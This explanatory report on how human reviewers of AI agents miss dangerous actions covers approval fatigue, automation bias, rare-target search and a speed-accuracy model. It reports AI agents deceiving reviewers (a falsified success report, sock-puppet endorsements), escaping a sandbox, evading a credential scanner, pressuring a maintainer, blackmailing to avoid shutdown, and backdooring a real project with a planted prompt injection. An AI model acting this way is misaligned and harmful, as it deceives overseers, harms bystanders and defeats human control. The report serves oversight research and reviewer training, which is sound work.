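# Training human reviewers to respond to escalating or adversarial behaviour from AI systems

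## What does a reviewer of an AI system do, and what can go wrong?

Organisations that let AI systems act on their own usually ask a human reviewer to check the work. A reviewer judges an AI system's actions or output and can approve, refuse or stop them, or refer the case to a colleague with more authority or expertise. Much of what reviewers now check comes from agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take actions over many steps, such as running commands or sending messages. The European Union's AI Act will require organisations that deploy high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, though Langer, Dachselt and colleagues point out in *Challenges of Human Oversight* that the Act leaves most of the technical detail to the system's developer. Reviewers' training has to cover cases in which a system exceeds its instructions,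 hides what it did or pressures the reviewer. Few researchers have tested such training on reviewers of AI agents, so the nearest evidence comes from fields such as aviation, medicine and baggage screening.

Suppose a software developer tells a coding agent to clean up old branches, the parallel copies of a project that pile up as people work on it. The agent lists the branches on the shared server and asks to run a command that would delete every one whose name fits a pattern. The developer meant only the copies on her own laptop, so she refuses. A minute later the agent asks to run nearly the same command, saying that she approved the deletion when she set the task. The vague instruction and the bulk deletion come from an incident described in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The refusal and the second request are invented,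 but Anthropic's engineers expected this kind of excuse. They hide an agent's prose from the software that checks its actions so that such arguments cannot sway the check.

### Approving, watching and auditing

The developer in this case is approving, which means she decides before the agent acts. She does this through an approval prompt, an on-screen request to allow or refuse one action. The prompt typically shows the command, and may also show the file it affects and the agent's reason. She can allow the action, refuse it, or grant standing permission for similar actions. The agent waits for her answer, so in principle she has as much time as she wants.

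Reviewing is more hurried in practice. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Of those who answered the questions on permissions, just under half said they read requests carefully, a third skim them and a fifth approve by default. These are self-reports, so the share who read carefully is probably lower. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Even a careful reader has to guess what a request will lead to. One interviewee approved an action, and the agent then did something different from what they expected.

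Refusing one command may not stop an agent from reaching the same end with another. Salerno and colleagues therefore want permission systems to separate rejecting an action from rejecting an entire approach. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a catalogue of design decisions for the software around AI models, warns that a bare "denied" invites retries and workarounds.

A reviewer who watches a run follows the agent's log or plan as it works and steps in when something looks wrong. She gets more context than a prompt gives, and can interrupt, redirect or stop the agent. But the agent goes on acting while she reads, and she can prevent harm only before an action takes effect. Runs have also grown long. Developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) speak of leaving agents to work "for days without interruption", and OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026)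 describes runs of hours, days or even weeks. Nobody can read a log for a week, so the reviewer of such a run waits for an alarm instead. OpenAI, for example, built a monitor that pauses the session and alerts the user, who must then work out what happened and decide whether the model may go on.

Auditing happens after the run, when the reviewer has the finished output and, if the tools kept one, a record of every step. She can correct the work, sometimes undo it, and narrow the agent's permissions for next time. She can take as long as her employer will pay for, but any harm during the run has already happened. The record can also be too long to review properly. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) cites a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, 7,230 words in all, to answer a question about which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart from west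 to east.

Auditing only the output would be quicker than also checking how the agent produced it, but it can miss a fault. In a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, an agent had to calculate the average speed of a group of fruit flies, but it used the speed of just one. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the benchmark's tolerance. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed the procedure.

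Passi and Singh count approval checkpoints as a kind of monitoring. It is useful to separate the two, because a reviewer is in a much stronger position when the agent waits for an answer than when it is already acting. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use agents, also counts setting limits and agreeing a plan beforehand as oversight. This earlier work determines much of what a reviewer will later face.

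### Error, overreach and adversarial behaviour

Something that looks wrong at any of these points may have different causes. An agent makes an honest error when it misreads the facts, for instance by mistaking a shared database for a test copy. It overreaches when it understands the goal but pursues it by means nobody authorised.

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, call this second fault overeagerness and distinguish it from scheming or sabotage, in which a model pursues goals that differ from the user's. They cut 100 real coding sessions partway and had another model play the user from there, steering the agent towards a temptation. In one set-up, the agent's own credential fails while a colleague's valid one is in a nearby file. Across 900 runs with three models, roughly seven in ten received the lowest possible score for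 overreach, and the models took the colleague's credential in 1% to 6% of runs. Overreach this serious is therefore uncommon, at least in short continuations of ordinary work. Written prohibitions help some models more than others. In a set-up with a locked file, an explicit ban on bypassing the protection stopped two of the models entirely, but Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 continued to bypass it.

Adversarial behaviour is behaviour that works against the reviewer's check through concealment, deception or pressure. It is defined by conduct because a reviewer can establish that a report left something out but can't inspect the system's motives. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from one of many simulations run to find such failures. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had objected to an experiment in its fictional laboratory, secretly replaced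 a key input with zeros and then posted a status report of a successful run. It admitted the change only when the project lead asked whether the report had left out any local changes.

A reviewer may not be able to tell what kind of problem they have from the broken rule alone. In the test transcripts of *The Agent Knew* (2026), one agent worked around a refused edit to a locked file and disclosed both the refusal and the workaround in its final report. Another reported that it had obtained permission to stop a cluster of machines, but the permission had arrived only after the shutdown. Both agents had acted without authority, but only the second agent's report would have misled its reader.

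Researchers find it hard to establish a model's intent even with a full record of what it did. To decide whether a model had made an ordinary mistake or had knowingly gone against its operator, Lynch and colleagues studied what it seemed to believe, what alternatives it had and what it wrote in its reasoning (which they treated with caution), and compared similar runs. A reviewer responding to an approval prompt has only one command and one explanation. OpenAI adds that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome that no one would approve. A model's openness about an action also doesn't reliably show that the action is acceptable. When a scanner for login credentials blocked OpenAI's long-running model, the model disguised the credential to get past the scanner and told the user it was doing so.

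The reviewer therefore has to base the response on the action, before anyone has determined the intent behind it. Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous: overeagerness, an honest mistake, a misaligned model, and prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads. It prescribes blocking the action in all four cases.

The usual consequences of a reviewer's mistakes favour this order. Stopping a dangerous action is a hit, letting one through is a miss, and stopping a harmless action is a false alarm. A false alarm generally delays the agent while it finds another way, whereas a miss may destroy a server full of other people's work. There are exceptions, since some processes do damage if they halt halfway, and a reviewer who refuses everything makes the agent useless. But the reviewer doesn't need a theory of the agent's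 motives to deal with either exception.

Anthropic applies the same logic in its automated checker, a separate model that allows or blocks actions in place of a person. If the checker blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and refers the matter to a human. The agent's intent matters later, when someone has to fix the cause. Lynch and colleagues note that a model that fails to recognise a harm needs different safeguards from one that recognises it and proceeds.

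### How behaviour escalates

A rule that counts refusals makes sense because problems often develop over several steps. Behaviour escalates when a system's actions grow in reach or severity, or when the system puts more pressure on the reviewer after a refusal.

An agent's access can grow from reading files to changing them, then to using credentials, then to acting outside its assigned space. OpenAI describes a model that noticed a missing resource, began logging in to other machines under its user's name, and then tried unsuccessfully to access other employees' machines. OpenAI rated the incident as low in severity. In an earlier incident that went further, staff had told the model to post its results only to Slack, the workplace chat service, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to publish on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a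 hole in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and published. Each step in such a sequence may go only slightly beyond the last, and the model in the second case could even point to a written instruction. A reviewer who compares the latest request with the original task is more likely to see how far the agent has drifted.

An agent can put pressure on the reviewer. In mild cases it repeats its request or argues for it, as in the case of the branches. It may also claim urgency or, in extreme cases, make threats. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the plotting library matplotlib, rejected a code change from an agent that went by the name MJ Rathbun. The agent then published a personal attack on him. According to The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, it was trying to shame him into accepting the change. Mossdorf reports in *WTF*,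 for the German news site heise, that the trouble came only a day after the rejection. The agent's operator later came forward, so it is fair to question how much of the attack was the agent's own doing, but Shambaugh had to deal with it either way.

AI systems have behaved worse in simulations. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* describes a 2025 test in which Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a supervisor to prevent its own shutdown. Lynch and colleagues write that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on those particular tests. Most reviewers are more likely to get a third or fourth request with a slightly better argument.

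### What a reviewer needs

Reviewers need more than skill to withstand adversarial behaviour from an AI system. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and derives from this four conditions that a reviewer must meet. First, she needs access to the relevant facts, meaning enough knowledge to see the risk and to know what would reduce it. Second, she needs the power to intervene, so a stop button that does nothing is not enough. Third, she needs self-control, which includes attention as well as will. The paper therefore counts oversight as ineffective if the job is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Fourth, she needs fitting intentions, meaning that she actually wants to reduce the risk. All four conditions come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

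Sterz and colleagues think training could in principle serve every one of these conditions. That seems optimistic for the power to intervene, since practice with a control helps only where the control exists. Applied to agents, their list of factors that help or hinder divides roughly as follows.

| Condition | What training can change | What depends on tools or the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the relevant facts | Knowing which commands are irreversible and what earlier failures looked like | Whether the prompt lists the branches it would delete; whether the log is readable |
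| Power to intervene | Familiarity with the controls | A working stop button, the authority to press it, and enough time |
| Self-control | Noticing one's own fading attention; practice in holding to a refusal | The number of prompts, the length of the shift, the design of the job |
| Fitting intentions | Understanding what the check is for | Competing duties; how managers treat people who stop the work |

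Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output with less checking than it needs. Sterz and colleagues list it as a threat to every condition in the table except the power to intervene. It becomes more likely as a system becomes more reliable, because a person with other work to do then has good reason to attend to that work instead. A long stretch without bad consequences can turn this habit into what psychologists call learned carelessness. A course that warns people about the bias doesn't remove their incentive to check less.

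Employers probably find intentions the easiest condition to overlook. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who must both guard against unfair rankings and invite only the best candidates, and these duties can conflict. The same conflict arises routinely with coding agents, because the developer who judges the deletion also wants the clean-up finished. Accountability may make a reviewer more attentive if she has to justify her decisions, but if she must file a report each time she overrules the system, she may overrule it too rarely. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes that designers cannot keep out a reviewer who means harm, though work that people find motivating and satisfying may make the right intentions more likely.

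## How often do reviewers catch dangerous actions, and why do they miss them?

In an experiment Anthropic reported in August 2026, people approved about six in seven of the dangerous commands in their approval prompts. The commands were not disguised, and anyone who read and understood one could have refused it. People did better in studies where they checked finished code or watched an agent use websites, but still missed a lot.

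### Approval prompts

Through a research company, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers who thought they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in a test environment, so none of the projects were their own. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no harm.

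Only 143 testers refused a dangerous command, which gives a hit rate (the share of dangerous actions that a reviewer stops) of 13.6%. With so many testers, chance would shift that figure by only about two percentage points either way. Anthropic's automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also did worse as a session went on, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early but only about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts.

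The 13.6% catch rate may not apply to developers in general. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result to explain why it was moving users from manual approval to the automated checker, so an independent repeat would be valuable. The testers had none of their own code at stake, which probably made them less careful than someone working next to a live customer database, although knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the result can't show whether every reviewer would catch about one in seven or a careful minority would catch nearly all of them. The difference matters to an employer deciding between training everyone and choosing better reviewers.

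The fall in the hit rate over a session also calls for some caution, because Anthropic doesn't report how many testers saw their dangerous command late or whether its timing was random. If hasty testers clicked through more prompts, they would make up more of those who saw it late, and the hit rate would fall even if no individual tester got worse.

A hit rate is also hard to interpret without the false alarm rate, the share of harmless actions that the reviewer stops. Anthropic doesn't give one for the testers, but in ordinary use people refuse about 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts, nearly all of which are presumably harmless. If the testers refused harmless commands about as often, they could tell dangerous commands from harmless ones to some extent early in a session, when they refused 17% of the dangerous ones. Late in a session they refused 5%, which is hardly more than the assumed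 rate for harmless commands.

Users approve 97% of requests in ordinary use, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many of them click by reflex. (An earlier Anthropic post put the rate at 93%.) Careful reviewers would also have a high approval rate, since almost every request is harmless. The plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work are more informative, because users reject 39% of them. Users have good reason to read a plan, since it is written in ordinary language and a correction at that point can save hours. They may also reject a plan because they prefer a different design, not because they see a danger. Even so, the difference between how often users reject plans and how often they reject other requests makes it hard to argue that they simply defer to the agent.

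Many users turn off some or all permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic counts 5% who allow any shell command and another 43% whose rules have almost the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off. Because many commands never reach a reviewer, the share of dangerous commands that reviewers catch when prompted overstates how much protection they provide.

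Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm therefore gets past manual approval in real work, but the hit rate can't be calculated from these sessions because Anthropic has no matching count of the harmful actions that users stopped.

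### Finished code

A reviewer of finished code has more information to work with, and no agent is waiting for her answer. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In two others, its code had a visible defect, which failed the automatic checks and came with a comment that exposed the problem. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, which broke a written requirement but passed the checks. Participants had to get the code to pass the checks before submitting it, and the researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functions.

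Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. The visible defects have no comparable detection rate, because the failed check exposed the fault and participants couldn't move on until the check passed.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first of two rounds, average confidence was 4.30 for the silent defects they fixed and 4.12 for the ones they missed. In the second round, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94. Dissanayake and colleagues don't report a separate figure for visible defects.

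Most participants tried to check the agent's work, but there were still 43 misses. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the compulsory checks, for instance by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own code. But many of these efforts could not have exposed the fault. In one task, the agent had to total a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example might not reveal this, and a test with a cancelled charge would not either. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the fault, because the balance should come to zero.

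| What the participant did | Missed defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the compulsory checks alone | 6 |
| Made only generic checks | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible fault, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the fault but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the fault but failed to fix it | 4 |

More than half of the misses came from reviewers whose efforts were too general to help. Telling these reviewers to check more would do little. They need to work out what could be wrong and then find a test that would reveal it. Programming skill seems to help. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

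After the first round, participants saw the results for their first three solutions. In the second round, they fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%. They didn't check more often, but their checks were better targeted. The study had no comparison group without these results, so practice may account for some of the gain. Average confidence on these tasks barely changed.

The overall figure of 39% depends heavily on which faults the researchers planted. Participants fixed one fault in 9 of 12 cases and another in only 1 of 12. Real projects are also far larger than these tasks, which probably makes silent defects harder to find.

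### Watching an agent at work

The interviews in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* suggest that developers rarely watch an agent while it works. The 17 developers mostly gave agents small tasks that finished quickly, which may be why they saw little need to watch. Twelve of them worked for the same company. The interviews took place in summer 2025, and habits may have changed as runs have grown longer.

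In the interviews, the developers talked most about reviewing the finished result, and they used shortcuts to do it. They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it went on to do, and passing tests as proof that the code was right. They skimmed files and summaries for anything odd. When they knew too little to judge, they trusted the agent. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier.

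These shortcuts save a lot of time, and the researchers see them as necessary adaptations to the volume of work. But silent defects pass the tests. Claude Code's users seem to read the plan closely, but that doesn't help if the agent later departs from it.

Watching an agent can help in some settings. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), Tang, Chen and colleagues built 16 mock websites, each with one manipulative design, such as a pre-ticked consent box or a confusingly worded question. The 22 participants did half of the tasks themselves. For the other half, they watched recordings of Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, and could pause the recording or skip the task if they disagreed with its actions.

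In the figures reported by Tang and colleagues, people avoided the manipulation more often when watching than when working alone in ten of the 16 tasks, equally often in four (everyone avoided it either way) and less often in two, though the paper states that oversight helped in 14. About 11 people did each task in each condition, so a single person could account for some of these differences. The largest gain was on the pre-ticked box, which 33% of people avoided when working alone and 80% when watching. On a site that made optional registration look compulsory, the rate fell from 40% to 25%.

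Part of the improvement came from caution. Participants often stopped the task because the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions, and not because they had spotted the manipulation. They were slightly less aware of manipulation when watching the agent than when working alone, reporting that they noticed none 66% of the time compared with 59%. Their attention had narrowed to what the agent was doing. "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones", one participant explained. Missing the manipulation would matter more where the reviewer can't abandon the task.

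Requests for confirmation don't solve the problem either. When Tang and colleagues ran Operator without supervision, it stopped to ask the user in five of the tasks, the same five in which the people watching later did worst. The agent asked for help at the right moments, but many participants would have let it continue.

Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions individually but interrupt the agent more often. New users interrupted it in 5% of turns and more experienced users in about 9%, according to a study that Anthropic published in February 2026, which appears in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users did so more often.

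Anthropic explains this as a change of strategy. New users tend to approve each action beforehand, whereas experienced users let the agent run and step in when they want to correct it. That may well be a better use of their attention, but we can't tell from the figures whether they catch more dangerous actions, because people interrupt for many reasons, including to add a detail they forgot. People who disliked working with the agent have also probably stopped using it, so the experienced users probably differ from the new users in more than experience.

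### Habituation

Habituation means paying less attention to a signal because it keeps recurring and is usually harmless. When the developer whose agent is cleaning up branches sees the first prompt, she reads the command, works out what it would do and allows it. Nothing bad happens. After thirty such prompts, she expects each request to be harmless before she reads it, and she clicks out of habit. When the command that would delete everyone's branches appears in the same box, with the same button in the same place, she allows it too.

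Anthropic's engineers call the result approval fatigue. Habituation could explain the fall in the hit rate from 17% to 5%, but so could boredom or a wish to finish the session. Habituation during the session can't explain why testers approved five out of six dangerous commands near the start, when they had seen few prompts. They may have brought a habit of approving prompts from other work. Some may also have read the command without understanding it. Fewer prompts would not have helped those testers, but lessons on dangerous commands might have.

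### Automation bias

Automation bias comes from trust in the agent, so it can develop even without prompts. A reviewer who has found nothing wrong in the agent's first few results starts to rely on signs that are quicker to check, such as passing tests or the agent's own summary. These signs are usually right, but they fail when the agent makes a mistake that the tests don't cover.

In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, one participant said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others said that an obvious failure, such as a citation to an article that didn't exist, had made them start checking again.

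This renewed attention may not last. In the experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct result came in between. Only six people faced the second situation, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive. If it holds up, one correct result may be enough to undo the effect of a warning. That would be a serious problem for a training course, since a reviewer may see hundreds of correct results between sessions.

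### Rare targets

Dangerous actions are also rare, and people are bad at finding rare things. The evidence comes from visual search, in which people report whether a display contains a particular target. When Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of displays with a target from 50% to 1%, people went from missing 7% of targets to missing 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Untrained people can miss 40% or more when a target appears in a tenth of displays or fewer, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Some professionals look for much rarer targets, such as the three or four cancers for every 1,000 women in North American breast screening (*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*).

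Wolfe and colleagues explain the effect through two changes in the searcher's decisions. When targets are rare, she gives up looking sooner, and something must resemble the target more closely before she reports it. Both changes lead to more misses, and the second also leads to fewer false alarms.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that people were much more inclined to answer "absent" when targets were rare, but found no reliable drop in their ability to tell targets from other items. Radiologists and airport security officers shifted about as much as novices. The true shift may be smaller than the combined estimate, because smaller studies reported larger shifts, a common sign that journals favour striking results.

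A simpler explanation is that reviewers' minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked the attention of 60 people as they searched for rare or common targets, and concluded that mind wandering was the main reason people missed the rare ones. This explanation calls for a different remedy, because a reviewer whose mind has wandered needs a break or a shorter shift more than a lower standard of proof.

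A reviewer reading approval prompts may likewise stop reading a long command after its familiar first words, or notice an odd option further along and decide that it is probably fine. One dangerous command after 50 harmless ones is a rate of about 2%, which is typical of the laboratory studies. But rarity can't fully explain why Anthropic's testers missed so much, because their miss rate was 86%, compared with 30% to 40% in the laboratory.

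Another reason for caution is that approving commands is more like sorting items one at a time than searching a picture. Feedback seems to matter a great deal in sorting tasks. Caruso and colleagues explain that people who learn after each answer whether they were right become more reluctant to put an item in the rare category, while people who get no feedback tend to start counting borderline items as belonging to it. So a reviewer who never hears how her approvals turned out might grow more suspicious with time, but Anthropic's testers seem to have grown less suspicious. One possible reason is that the work itself provides feedback, since after each approval the agent carries on and nothing breaks.

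The tendency to miss rare targets has proved hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including having two people search together and forcing people to answer more slowly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one helped people detect more rare targets. This remedy used short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback, but it also increased false alarms.

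### Time pressure

A reviewer in a hurry decides on less evidence. Psychologists describe this trade-off between speed and accuracy with evidence-accumulation models. In a simple version, the reviewer keeps a running total of evidence that starts midway between two thresholds, "dangerous" and "harmless". Each clue moves the total towards one of them, and she decides when it reaches either threshold.

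Clues can mislead a reviewer. In the request to delete branches, the developer's instruction to clean up suggests that the action is harmless. The pattern that selects the branches suggests that it is dangerous, but only once she has worked out what it matches. When the thresholds are far apart, she takes in many clues before she answers, and the misleading ones tend to cancel out. Haste brings the thresholds closer together, so she answers after fewer clues, and one or two misleading ones can determine her answer.

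Suppose that the total moves towards the right answer at an average rate *v*, with random noise of size *s*, and that each threshold lies at a distance *a* from the start. The chance of a wrong answer is then

1 / (1 + e^(2*av*/*s*²))

When *v* and *s* are both 1 and *a* is 1.5, the reviewer is wrong about 5% of the time. If hurrying halves *a*, she answers in roughly a third of the time, but her error rate rises to 18%.

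Her expectations also affect where the total starts. When targets are rare, it starts closer to the threshold for "harmless", according to *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue*. She then needs less evidence to allow an action than to refuse it. The table gives the chance that she allows a dangerous action, assuming that haste lowers the thresholds but does not change the starting point.

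| Starting point | No hurry (*a* = 1.5) | In a hurry (*a* = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| Midway between the thresholds | 5% | 18% |
| 0.5 closer to "harmless" | 13% | 59% |

The settings are invented, so only the pattern matters. Haste and a low expectation of danger do far more damage together than their separate effects would suggest, because a hurried reviewer who expects no trouble starts so close to judging an action harmless that one reassuring clue can be enough to convince her. A reviewer approving her fiftieth prompt of the afternoon with a deadline approaching is in roughly this position.

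There is little direct evidence on how time pressure affects reviewers of agents. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. That fits the model, but the repair itself must have taken some of the extra time, and the researchers didn't test different deadlines. Longer tasks didn't always have better results, either. The task with the worst result (1 of 12 defects fixed) took 8.7 minutes on average, while the one with the best (9 of 12) took 6.1.

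In the model, extra time helps only if *v* is above zero, which means that the evidence the reviewer is looking at must, on average, favour the right answer. If she reruns an example that works whether or not the code is faulty, *v* is zero and she learns nothing, however many times she does so. She needs better evidence, such as the balance after a charge and an equal refund.

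## How do AI systems mislead or pressure the people who check them?

The reviewers in those experiments missed a lot even though nobody was trying to fool them. In July 2026, an agent running Mythos 5, a restricted model that Anthropic sells for cybersecurity work, spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into a real software project. It disguised the code, argued with a bystander who exposed it, and invented a second person to take its side.

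The agent was taking a test set by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies what advanced AI systems can do. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the task was to break into a simulated company network and find a protected piece of data. When its first attempts failed, the agent searched the open internet for anything related to the exercise. Two coincidental matches led it to a pair of software developers who had nothing to do with AISI. It decided to plant malicious code in a program one of them maintained, wrongly assuming that a machine inside the simulated network would install the next update.

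### What the maintainer saw

The program was myNetwork, an open-source network scanner. Anyone can propose a change to such a project through a pull request, and the maintainer decides whether to merge it into the software or close the request. The maintainer was therefore the reviewer, although nobody had told them they were reviewing an AI system.

*Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a pull request that an AI agent presented as a crash fix. The fix worked, but the pull request also contained malicious code. In a message that Willison (2026) reproduces from AISI's technical report, the agent said it had done "a quick self-review" and believed the change was ready to merge. It also wrote to two developers under invented names and sent them five file transfers. Two contained malicious code, and the agent used the other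 three to try to persuade the recipient to merge the change.

The first person known to have objected was Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas. He found the hidden code while looking for projects to contribute to after more than 20 internship rejections, and he posted a warning on the project's page. The agent replied from two accounts it controlled, arguing in detail that he was wrong, according to a Reuters interview carried in NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student*.

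An AI agent used two accounts to make its own denial look independently confirmed. The second account claimed to have reviewed the code and found no malware, and the first thanked it for the "independent verification". Anyone reading the page would have seen what looked like two people disagreeing with one. According to a summary of its reasoning, the agent had planned to post the endorsement a few minutes after the denial so that it would look like "independent feedback rather than coordinated".

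The agent also rewrote the history of its proposed change to remove the evidence. It then replaced the malicious code with a new variant while publicly claiming to have fixed an accidental mistake, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. It used three versions of the malicious code, replacing each one after someone had flagged it. A maintainer checking Demir's warning could therefore have found different code from what Demir had read.

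The maintainer closed the pull request. AISI credits a human maintainer with catching the code, whereas The Hacker News and SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* give much of the credit to Demir. The second account seems more accurate because Demir's warning came before the refusal. If so, the maintainer relied on someone else to find the danger, and few reviewers of approval prompts have an outsider checking what they are asked to approve.

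Checking the agent's work was itself risky. The agent had also filed a false bug report with hidden instructions telling AI coding assistants to run a script. A member of the public who suspected the script ran it in an isolated environment to see what it did, and the agent briefly had access to that environment. Running the script was a natural way to investigate it, but it was also what the bug report was designed to bring about. The same test on the person's ordinary computer could have done real damage.

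Demir assumed he had caught a human hacker. "I actually thought it was a human because it was clearly lying to me", he told Reuters. The mistake did no harm, because he had based his warning on the code. But a reviewer who knew the author was an AI system, and shared Demir's belief that such systems don't lie to developers, would have had a reason to accept its denial.

### How AISI found out, and how much the case can show

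On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of its test systems. Staff started reading the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. But the agent had started its unsanctioned activity on 25 July and had carried out most of its campaign before staff responded. AISI had general monitoring for suspicious traffic, but none built to watch the evaluation as it ran. "You just don't test without monitoring", Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

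AISI had run the exercise 122 times across seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The other two came from one of the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's campaign, so they are not 19 separate failures. The figures also can't be used to rank the two models, because AISI hasn't established that it tested them under matching conditions.

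The test conditions made misbehaviour more likely. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. It had not told them to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that it could solve the task only by exceeding its limits, though some agents exceeded them even when they had what they needed. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind such incidents. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks", she says. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, which studies scheming by AI systems, is more worried, because agents from several developers have used methods their operators had not authorised.

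Mitchell's point explains the agent's attack better than its impersonation of a satisfied user, since nobody had asked it to deceive anyone. AISI sees the deception as a by-product of a persistent agent pursuing a hard task. It also reports no clear sign of similar activity outside testing, so the incident can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary reviewer will face a campaign like this. The incident is more useful as a detailed record of one such campaign, including the agent's plans, which reviewers don't normally see.

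### When an agent's explanation is wrong

AISI could not say at first whether the agent knew it was dealing with real people. The agent reasoned at one point that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", but it appears to have treated the two developers as part of the exercise. This uncertainty affects reviewers too, because an agent's explanation can mislead them even if the agent is not lying.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) replayed the session from just before the agent submitted its malicious code. On long tasks, agents periodically condense their history into a summary and continue from that. The researchers edited this summary, inserting up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. In some copies of the session, they let the model continue its task on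 a simulated internet. In others, they asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of bounds and would cause harm. But even with all 16 additions, it continued to attack or prepare an attack in all 25 runs. In another 25 runs, the researchers added a section to the summary with an explicit instruction not to attack, and it continued in three of them. In Anthropic's own replays from one point in the session, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time and three other models did so 0% to 13% of the time, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

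Five of the six other models in AISI's main comparison also attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The sixth, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, didn't attack. The mismatch between the models' answers and their actions depends partly on the question, and it was clear in only three of the seven models when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real.

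These results suggest that an agent can correctly tell a reviewer that its next action is unsafe and still go ahead with it. However, AISI put its questions to separate copies of the session, so the results don't show whether asking during the task would have changed what the agent did next.

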